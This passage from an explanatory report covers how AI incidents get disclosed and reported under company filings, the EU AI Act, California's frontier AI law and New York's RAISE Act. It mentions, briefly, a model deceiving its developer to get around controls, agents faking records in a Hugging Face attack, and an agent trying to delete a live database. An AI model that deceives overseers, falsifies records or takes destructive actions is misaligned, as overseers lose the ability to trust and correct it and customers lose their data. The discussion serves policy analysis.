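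US law requires these filings to cover risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a serious injury may not appear in them. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI, possibly because a single accident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company.

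Companies warn of general risks more often than they admit specific incidents. For 67% of system failures, the company's filings disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in the next report. Such a warning can be as vague as Microsoft's 2018 statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which doesn't show whether a flaw has hurt anyone.

### Legal duties to report

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) sets out the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and a discriminatory score could qualify. But a company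 can report only what it has noticed, and the maker of the hospital risk score apparently learned of the bias from outside researchers.

The duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They normally have 15 days to tell a national authority, or 10 if someone has died. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A separate duty has covered developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers of high-risk systems report to authorities, not the public, so researchers may never see the individual cases.

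California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers fewer events. Developers of the largest models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Several kinds of incident can happen without an attacker. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

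The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so it might qualify only if the agents' faked records amounted to that kind of deception. A chatbot's harmful reply to a suicidal teenager probably wouldn't qualify, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model in the usual sense. The office is due to start publishing anonymous summaries in January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a similar range of safety incidents. Neither state's law would cover ordinary incidents such as an AI system deleting a database or ranking a patient wrongly.

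The laws also give less attention to near misses than some researchers would like. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that could have caused harm but didn't as incidents, whereas the EU's definition requires actual harm. If an agent tried to delete a live database and failed only because its password had expired, the event would not meet the EU's definition, even though the agent might succeed in deleting another customer's database.
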